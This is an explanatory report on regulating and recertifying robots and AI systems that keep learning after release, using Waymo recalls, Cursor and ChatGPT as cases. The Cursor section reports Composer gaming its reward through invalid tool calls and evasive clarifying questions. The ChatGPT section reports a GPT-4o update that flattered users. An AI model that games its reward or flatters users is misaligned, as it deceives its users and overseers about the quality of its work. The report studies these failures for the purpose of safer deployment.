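A safety approval can cover a design, a software version, a process or an operator. A design approval covers every robot built to the same specification. A version approval covers one numbered software release. A process approval covers how a company develops, tests and releases its products. An operator approval lets a company run a service in a particular place, as permits for driverless cars do.

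Approvals of designs and versions are poorly suited to a policy that keeps changing. To approve a design, an assessor examines a sample robot and assumes the others behave like it. After an update, a robot with the same motors and brakes may behave differently. A version approval avoids this problem but covers only one set of parameters, so a learner that releases 750 versions in three days would need 750 approvals.

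Approvals of processes and operators can remain valid through an update, but an assessor learns less from them about the policy currently controlling the arm.

### Which safety claims survive a change

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about a system, often that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) explain how engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until a test result or proof can support each directly. The case also records its context and assumptions. One assumption in their example is that the engineers have identified all hazards.

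The main claim for the shelf robot might be that it is acceptably safe when restocking this chain's shelves at night. The table shows how three changes affect the supporting claims. The new gripper is longer and heavier. The new task is to put glass bottles on the top shelf, which the robot has not used before. The routine update changes only the policy's parameters.

| Claim | Evidence | New gripper | New task | Routine update |
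|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it hits a person | Braking and sensor tests | Lapses | Uncertain | Holds |
| The robot stays in its permitted area | Tests of movement limits | Lapses | Lapses | Holds |
| The robot does not drop dangerous objects | Grip tests for each product | Lapses | Lapses | Uncertain |
| Products stay put on the shelf | 30,000 trials without harm | Lapses | Lapses | Uncertain |
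| Staff can stop the robot | Training and drills | Uncertain | Holds | Holds |

The gripper affects the most claims, even though the policy may stay the same. Suppose its weight reduces the arm's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². By the earlier formula, the stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 20 to 22.5 cm. A backup controller is set to take control 25 cm before a line, but the arm can travel 5 cm between checks, so the controller might act only 20 cm before the line. The arm could then cross the line by 2.5 cm.

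The new task also undermines the assumption that the hazard list is complete. Because the robot never worked at head height, the list may not include a glass bottle falling from there.

The routine update is harder to judge. Claims about the brakes still hold because the safety functions do not depend on the policy, but the update may have made the robot worse at handling jars. The maker will miss this kind of forgetting if it treats every claim as still valid, but treating them all as lapsed means repeating all the tests each month.

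In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose sorting the claims after each change into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then renew the invalid and uncertain claims, prioritizing them by their importance for safety and the cost of new evidence. Software could rerun checks that take few resources, while people review the difficult claims. This would help with the upkeep of safety cases, which an earlier survey the paper cites found to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. The sorting is still a proposal, because the team has implemented only the design stage, for an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store.

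Automatically updating an assurance case works better for conventional control software. Yan and colleagues can rerun mathematical proofs when a software model changes and add the results to the case. Their examples include an unscrewing robot that adapts to new types of screw. The proofs cover small models of control logic, which could include a rule that the arm never moves after an emergency stop.

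Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification scales badly to large learned policies, and that a good benchmark score does not establish that the complete machine is safe. For now, the shelf robot's safety case would have to combine proofs about its safety functions with trials of its policy.

### EU machinery law

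Robots sold in the EU will come under the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force.

Most machines need no outside approval under the Regulation. The maker assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation and declares on its own responsibility that the machine complies. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must take part if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

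Putting cartons on shelves is not a safety function, so if conventional software enforces the shelf robot's speed limit and stops, the maker can generally assess the robot without a notified body, however often the policy learns. If a learned detector stops the arm when a hand comes near, a notified body may have to assess the detector. It would examine only the detector, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

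Whether it has to do so for a frozen detector is unclear. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour and that the term may cover more than many technologists assume. It could cover only detectors that keep learning after release, or any detector that got its behaviour from machine learning.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A frozen neural network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour directly, so the exclusion could be read as covering it or not. Official guidance may help, although it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the editors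 had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

After release, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

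A planned carton update does not meet the first condition, but the maker must still include it in the original risk assessment if it was foreseen at the time of sale. A long gripper that the supermarket chain fits on its own initiative could meet all three conditions, for example if it requires an extra scanner connected to the stopping system. The chain would then have to carry out the new assessment, since the duty falls on whoever makes the modification.

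The definition fits learned behaviour poorly. Suppose the chain trains the robots itself, against the maker's plan, and they begin to leave jars half over the edge of a shelf. This is a new hazard, but the change may not be substantial under the definition's wording because the remedy is retraining rather than a guard or a stronger frame. Authorities could still intervene, since they can order corrections or a recall for a machine that endangers people even if it meets the formal requirements.

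The threshold for new approval is much lower for a learned safety system with a type certificate from a notified body. The maker must report every modification that may affect compliance, and each one needs an addition to the certificate. A hand detector that learned daily might need daily additions. The maker could instead have a notified body approve and audit its whole quality system, or freeze the detector between occasional releases.

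The Regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. Learning must not change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and a self-evolving control system must not take the robot beyond its defined task and movement space. An update that sends the shelf robot to the top shelf could therefore break the law even if the robot drops no bottles. The maker must also be able to produce a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

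### The AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment.

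The Act also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. For example, if the shelf robot often fails on the bottom shelf, staff may stop sending it there. The fleet then records less work on that shelf, so the robot may perform even worse there after the next update.

These rules will apply to robots late and indirectly. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempted machinery from most of the Act. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the machinery change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

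The Commission has to carry over the requirements that cover feedback loops, as well as those on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. It does not have to carry over the article on changes determined in advance, so robot makers may have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own exception for planned changes, which is less specific about what counts as a plan. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

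### Cars, medical devices and robot standards

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a carmaker to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update system. For every update, the carmaker must also assess and record whether the change affects any system that needed official approval. A new map display can be released under the certificate, while a change to approved steering or braking functions may need an extension of the vehicle's approval.

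The UN's newer regulation on automated driving, which its vehicle bodies prepared for adoption in 2026, goes further in assessing the manufacturer. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with an assurance case, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A maker that follows the plan can release those changes without a new application. The guidance also distinguishes updates that are the same on every device from those that differ by site, a choice that also arises for robot fleets.

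Robot standards focus on the machine and its safety functions. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was substantially revised in 2025. It covers topics such as speed limits, stops and the design of the surrounding workplace, but includes no procedure for approving new policy parameters. ISO is also developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. These include humanoids, for which an emergency stop can itself be dangerous.

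### One carton update, three kinds of approval

Suppose the maker finishes version 13, the carton update, for a fleet of 96 robots. The maker plans to release an update every month, and an outside review takes four weeks. These figures are invented, except for the failure rates and test sizes, which come from earlier examples.

If every version needs approval, the maker freezes version 13 and sends the assessor the file, the test results and the revised assurance case. The assessor repeats some tests and approves that exact file, and the robots reject any other file.

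The advantage of a new review is that an independent person examines evidence about the policy that will run in the shop. The disadvantage is that the review delays the update. At the 295 extra failures a day in the earlier drift example, the fleet fails roughly 8,300 extra times during the review. A maker that wants to avoid repeated reviews may also combine many changes in one large update, which makes faults harder to trace.

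The case for waiting for approval is convincing when an update could injure someone, because preventing injuries matters more than preventing dropped cartons, and the maker can take the robots off cartons in the meantime. It is weaker when the update affects only packaging. The assessor may also want evidence from real shops before allowing the update into them, which is circular. Supervised trials can help, and the EU's July 2026 amendments let member states permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in machinery.

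**Approving a range of changes in advance.** The maker could adapt the FDA's three-part plan before the first robot enters a shop:

| Part of the plan | What it contains for the shelf robot |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New packaging for products up to 2 kg, on shelves already in use; no change to the gripper, hand detector, speed limit or list of tasks |
| Protocol | Train on labelled fleet recordings, pass the 160-combination regression suite, then release in stages until 33,000 episodes pass without harm |
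| Impact assessment | The robot may become worse with jars, so retest jars and keep version 12 ready on every robot |

The new cartons weigh 1 kg and go on existing shelves, so version 13 falls within the range. Suppose it fails two jar tests, then fails them again when the engineer repeats them. The plan does not allow its release. After retraining with more jar recordings, the policy passes, and the staged release begins without another application. A later update for 3 kg bottles falls outside the range and needs a full review.

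Drift is often unexpected, but a plan can cover unforeseen changes by naming the type of change. For example, "new packaging" covers glossy cartons even if nobody predicted that the dairy would introduce them. The wording must not be too broad, since a plan that permits "improved handling" would permit nearly anything.

A more serious objection is that an update with a permitted purpose can still cause behaviour that is not permitted. An update for handling cartons, for example, might also teach the arm to reach in from the side. The protocol has to catch this but may not. Ruiz and colleagues found that a policy could keep its skills in familiar scenes and lose them in altered ones, so a protocol that tested only familiar scenes would have approved it. The assessor therefore needs the power to reopen the protocol when research or an accident reveals a gap. The protocol should also compare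 every candidate with the version the assessor originally examined, so that small losses do not add up unnoticed.

The assessor can approve the maker's update process by examining how the maker selects data, chooses tests, authorises releases and handles incidents. If the process is sound, the maker can release version 13 without new approval. The assessor later audits the records.

This approach works for any number of updates, but it provides the least direct evidence about each one. If one of twelve releases in a year skipped a required test and the auditor examines three at random, the auditor has a 25% chance of finding it. By the time of the audit, the robots may have used that version for months. A company can also follow its process perfectly and still release a harmful policy because its tests miss the problem.

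Supporters can reply that audits should be combined with live monitoring and mandatory incident reports, as in the UN's approach to automated driving. They can also point out that approving one version does not show whether the company would notice a problem that appeared a month later.

In 2017, the FDA began testing a version of process approval with nine companies. This precertification pilot explored lighter review of software from developers with a strong record. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legislation. That outcome reflects the limits of the FDA's legal powers as much as the merits of the idea, so it does not show that process approval is unsafe.

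Process approval may favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a quality department over many products. About 98% of companies in the EU machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble. A small maker may find it cheaper to get one narrow plan approved.

| | Every version | Range of changes | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for outside review of version 13 | Four weeks | None | None |
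| Extra failures during that wait | About 8,300 | None | None |
| Who decides on 3 kg bottles | The assessor | The assessor | The maker, within its approved process |
| Most likely weakness | Robots stay out of date | The protocol misses a hazard | Auditors find a bad release late |

The shelf robot's maker could reasonably combine these approaches. Full review suits a new gripper or hand detector, because such changes are rare and can cause injury. An approved range suits monthly policy updates, with audits to check that the maker follows the plan.

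Continuous updating is harder to reconcile with the protocol, because no version of the policy runs long enough to complete it. An assessor can therefore approve only the updating process and the fixed limits around the policy. This may be acceptable for a robot that stacks cereal boxes behind a barrier, where even a bad policy can do little harm, but it is much harder to justify for a robot that pours hot water beside a child.

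### Counting computing power after release

Some AI rules depend on how much computation went into training a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can perform many tasks) is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such rules are easier to apply to a single large training run than to the repeated updates of a fleet that learns continually.

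The Act's preamble counts computation from activities before deployment, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, toward a model's training total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later training of its model as part of that model's lifecycle. This suggests that learning after release does not create a new model each time, but it is somewhat unclear how to add later computation to the original total.

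Robot makers often adapt a model that another company trained. As an approximate test, the guidelines treat the maker as the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Its duties then cover only the modification.

A common estimate shows how far fleet learning usually is from that level:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

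Suppose the original model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the small units into which a model divides text, images or actions. That training used about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 8 × 10²². A monthly fleet update that trains all the parameters on 10 billion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or a thousandth of the original amount.

No single update comes close to the one-third threshold. Even if a regulator added the updates together, the maker would not pass it until update 334, after nearly 28 years. Splitting the same training into thousands of smaller updates would not change the total, which depends on how much data is processed.

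The threshold helps identify who must document a powerful general model. It is a poor signal for when a robot needs new safety tests, because a short training run can ruin a skill and a new gripper can make an arm dangerous without any training.

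## What driverless cars and software assistants do in practice

Driverless cars and software assistants already learn from use on a much larger scale than any research fleet of robots. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, handles over 400 million requests for code suggestions a day. Waymo's cars run fixed releases, while Cursor's models can change several times a day.

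### How a rare event becomes a release

Driverless cars learn by periodic retraining. The company trains each new model centrally on recordings from the fleet, and a car's own model stays fixed between releases.

Most driving is uneventful, so a carmaker has to decide which moments are worth uploading. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how the company did this for its driver-assistance software, which a human driver has to supervise. Engineers wrote 221 triggers, or rules for when customers' cars should save a clip. One applied when the camera and radar disagreed, and another when detected objects flickered in and out. After retraining, the new network ran silently in customers' cars, and engineers used its mistakes to guide the next round of collection. Tesla repeated this cycle seven times and collected about a million ten-second clips. It has since rebuilt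 much of the software, but still releases it in numbered versions.

Waymo described a similar loop in December 2025. A model called the Critic searches the fleet's driving for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives to train on, tests the retrained driving model in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, covers all driverless software older than the release of 7 November 2024. A recall can identify a fault by release date only if every car with that release runs the same software.

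The best-documented example is a fault around school buses, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces to the software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously wrong alone, so testing each separately could easily have missed the fault.

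Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cases had become more frequent. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. No collisions resulted, but police or school authorities issued 12 citations.

The fix may not have been enough. The Austin school district told CBS News that it issued another citation after Waymo said it had solved the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had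 received no citations since March.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Despite such faults, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The rates were 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

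The comparison, which is the company's own, works as follows:

1. Analysts take police records from the counties where Waymo operates and count the passenger vehicles that crashed on roads other than freeways. They divide this by the miles people drove on such roads.
2. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city.
3. They raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach police records.
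4. They compare the result with the crashes that Waymo has to report to the regulator, whoever was at fault.

Counting vehicles rather than crashes matters because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing the number of crashed Waymo cars with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be smaller, but still 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and that comparison uses no such correction.

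An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police, although they did worse than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The reductions in the two studies differ partly because the studies count different crashes and cover different years.

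The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the 82% figure does not show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober person. The figure also combines many software releases. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would expect about 13 of them over 10 million miles instead of 7. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect that change only about two-thirds of the time. The school-bus fault would not have appeared in the crash data, because it caused no collisions.

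The record is therefore strong evidence that a fleet can receive regular central updates and still have a low injury rate on city streets. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of any single update, and it does not cover freeways.

### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

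In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, a rule that is sensible by itself may have overridden a more important one.

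Waymo restricted freeway driving and prepared an update that helped its cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if they might be in one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Three of the cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. That day, Waymo limited where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

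On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo continued to test on freeways elsewhere with trained staff behind the wheel.

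On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls that each covered 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other a crash on 8 May, described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

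### Rare for one car, regular for a fleet

Closed-lane incidents are very rare for any one car. In late 2025 the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). At that pace it would cover about 11 million miles in the 40 days to 9 November, or one incident per million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would need a century to drive a million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since many of the fleet's miles were on city streets.

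Waymo's fleet as a whole has enough of these incidents to learn from, with at least 13 in April and May, yet its cars still entered closed lanes in October. Roadworks vary a great deal, and crews may close a lane with cones, a patrol car or a construction vehicle. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated car can identify everything on the road and still fail to understand the context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). For example, a patrol car weaving slowly across the lanes looks like a slow vehicle to overtake unless the driver knows why it is weaving.

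The June update may have helped despite these incidents. Waymo expanded its California service area in August, so its cars may have met more roadworks in the autumn than in the spring. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure rate rose or fell.

The shared software also caused failures to cluster. On 18 May, seven cars made similar mistakes in one place, and seven human drivers would probably not all have made them.

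### How fast a fleet-wide fix is

Sending software to thousands of cars is quick. Finding the fault and testing a remedy takes longer, as the table shows.

| Problem | First event in the record | Update began | Update complete | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November | 17 November | 56 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 16 June | 29 June | 79 |
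| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | Mid-September | 6 November | 182 |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Not by 20 November | – | – |

Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone updates each reached the whole fleet in less than two weeks. The steps before each rollout took more than six weeks. In the case where those steps took less time, more than five weeks passed before Waymo decided to release a fix.

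Restrictions are much faster. Waymo limited all 4,488 cars within two days of the three incidents on 9 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes a similar temporary remedy for flooded roads. Waymo used weather controls and changed maps to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood while engineers worked on a lasting remedy. But restrictions can be too narrow to work, as the one on 6 November was.

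The shelf robot's maker should likewise expect diagnosis to take much longer than the download.

### Is a recall a form of recertification?

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates possible defects afterwards rather than approving systems in advance. In a recall, the company must state the defect, the affected software and the remedy. This resembles recertification because it ties a safety claim to a particular software version.

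Waymo, however, updated its cars before it issued each recall. It decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December 2025, two weeks after the last car had received the fix. In May 2025, it filed the recall for software older than the November 2024 release. Nobody outside the company had to agree that either remedy worked before the cars used it. The regulator's inquiry into the school-bus fix began almost a year after the update, so it is closer to a late audit than to prior approval.

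California's freeway ban works like a requirement to renew approval, because Waymo must produce evidence before it can resume freeway driving. The ban covers a type of road rather than a software version, so the cars can keep driving where their record is good. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed it as a firmer response than regulators had given before.

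Recall filings are a valuable public record. Without them, nobody outside Waymo would know that a change in prediction had caused the school-bus fault. But driverless cars can injure people, and because recalls mostly come after something has gone wrong, preventing the first accident depends on the company's own tests.

### Cursor's models that train on their users

Cursor updates its models much more often. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

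expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when p is above 25%. The expected reward from a suggestion is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%.

Training uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the model in the direction

average of [reward × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the chance that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s. The gradient gives the change in parameters that would make that suggestion more likely, so a positive reward makes the suggestion more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. The calculation needs on-policy data, which comes from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to give the new model to users before it can calculate the next update. In 2025, a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

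The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures come from the same comparison, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Programmers who used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79. The improvement is almost entirely in fewer interruptions, which is useful but does not show that the model learned to write better code.

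Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs regression tests and releases the new version to users if it passes.

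In a comparison between groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users or the margin of error.

Cursor also describes two ways Composer learned to earn reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

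Robots could learn similar habits. If a maker discards every episode that ends in an emergency stop, the shelf robot isn't penalized for triggering a stop when a jar begins to slip. If operators take over whenever the robot hesitates, and it gets credit for the finished task, it may learn to hesitate. The maker should keep aborted episodes in the data and track how often the robot asks for help.

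Jain notes that, unlike Cursor, most companies train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a named model every few months. GitHub, whose Copilot is a rival assistant, trains dozens of candidate models a month for its edit suggestions, but tests each one offline, with its own staff and in a trial with some customers. Cursor also still makes larger named releases, such as Composer 2.5 in May 2026. It attributed that model's improvements to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

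### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably added to the flattery because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

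The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the user results were positive.

The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. If a rating rewards flattery during training, it will also reward it in the trial. A test can catch a flaw in the reward only if it measures something else. The testers' unease was independent evidence, although nobody could quantify it.

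By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then added tests for flattery and said it would let behaviour problems block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give testers' judgements more weight and offer some updates to volunteers first.

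### Why robots have less room for mistakes

The table compares these systems with the shelf robot.

| | Software assistant | Driverless car | Shelf robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Often a rejected edit, sometimes harmful advice | A crash | A broken jar or an injury |
| Undoing an update | About a day for ChatGPT | Restrictions in days, fixes in weeks | Quick only if the old policy suits the current hardware |
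| Feedback | Accepted edits, ratings and later messages | Crashes, citations and recordings | Whether the product is in place |
| Time to get a label | Seconds for Tab, up to an hour for Composer | Weeks, for the school-bus pattern | Minutes, usually from a person |

Cursor can experiment with Tab because a bad suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment. Cursor also receives 400 million requests a day, about 40,000 times the 9,834 episodes that the 96-robot phone-packing fleet completed in its day of work. Not every request produces a visible suggestion and a response, but the gap is so large that a robot fleet cannot copy Cursor's schedule just by sending updates faster.

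Developers of software assistants can also replace some real use with simulation. Jackson and colleagues point out that coding is much easier to simulate accurately than robotics, and that the user is the hardest part to simulate.

Chat assistants can still do serious harm, particularly when people ask about their health or personal lives. Restoring an older model does not undo decisions people made on the newer one's advice, just as it does not repair physical damage caused by a robot.

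### Approval and finished work

Robots have one advantage over software assistants in that their feedback can be better. A user's rating shows whether they liked the assistant's answer, which depends on whether it was true, but also on its tone, what the user hoped to hear and whether they could spot a mistake. Whether a robot put a carton on the right shelf can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of the robot.

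Collecting more ratings does not correct users' preference for flattery. Suppose 60% of users approve of an honest answer and 70% approve of a flattering one. With 1,000 ratings for each answer, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and with a million it is about 0.1. The extra data removes most of the random variation but leaves the ten-point gap, so training favours the wrong answer more reliably.

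Jackson and colleagues reply that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, because they are trying to get something done. This argument is good for code, which has to run, but weaker for advice, whose results may appear months later or never. Keeping a code suggestion is also better evidence that it was useful than accepting it, so GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports characters that users both accepted and retained.

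Passengers would be poor judges of a driverless car for the same reason. Someone who is late for work may be pleased that the taxi did not wait behind a school bus. Passengers can also mistake an uneventful journey for safe driving, since none of the cars that passed a school bus because of the August fault hit anyone.

Labels of physical success can also be wrong. Random mistakes by human labelers tend to cancel out as the data grows, but a camera with no view of the back of the shelf will miss the same kinds of failures every time. A policy trained on those labels may learn to leave products where they look correct on camera. The shelf robot's maker could check a sample of shelves the next morning, by which time a badly placed jar may have fallen and a customer may have found a misplaced carton of oat milk.

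## Whether fleet learning can replace the initial training run

Since anyone can check whether a carton is on the right shelf, a maker might hope to skip most of the training before release and let the fleet learn on the job. People who say that fleet learning could replace the initial training run may mean any of three claims:

- A fleet can learn from nothing.
- A fleet can make up for less pretraining.
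- Fleet updates can replace the next full retraining, so the maker trains a policy from the beginning only once.

### Starting from nothing

Google's robot fleets came closest to learning from scratch. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms picked objects out of bins over four months. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) taught seven arms 12 tasks, such as lifting a plastic carrot and putting food on a plate. In *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023), one-armed wheeled robots moved misplaced rubbish into the right bins in three office buildings.

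| System | Robots | Attempts | Help at the start | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | 7 | 580,000, then 28,000 more | A script that succeeded 15–30% of the time | 96% at lifting unfamiliar objects |
| MT-Opt | 7 | About 750,000 on its most common task alone | Two simple scripts | 89% at lifting any object, 58% on average over 12 tasks |
| Office waste sorting | 20 in practice rooms, 23 in offices | 572,500 | Scripts, simulation and a pretrained vision model | 84% of misplaced objects sorted in test scenes |

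QT-Opt's success rate at grasping unfamiliar objects rose from 87% to 96% when its robot arms collected another 28,000 grasps using the policy being trained. These grasps added only 5% to the data but cut failures by about two-thirds.

None of the fleets started from nothing, however. An arm that moves at random rarely lifts anything, so engineers wrote scripts that sometimes worked, which gave the learner successes to reinforce. The waste-sorting robots also needed a vision model that marked misplaced objects and showed which bin they belonged in. Without it, they sorted 59% of the objects instead of 84%. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67%, or 46% if it also started from a poor policy.

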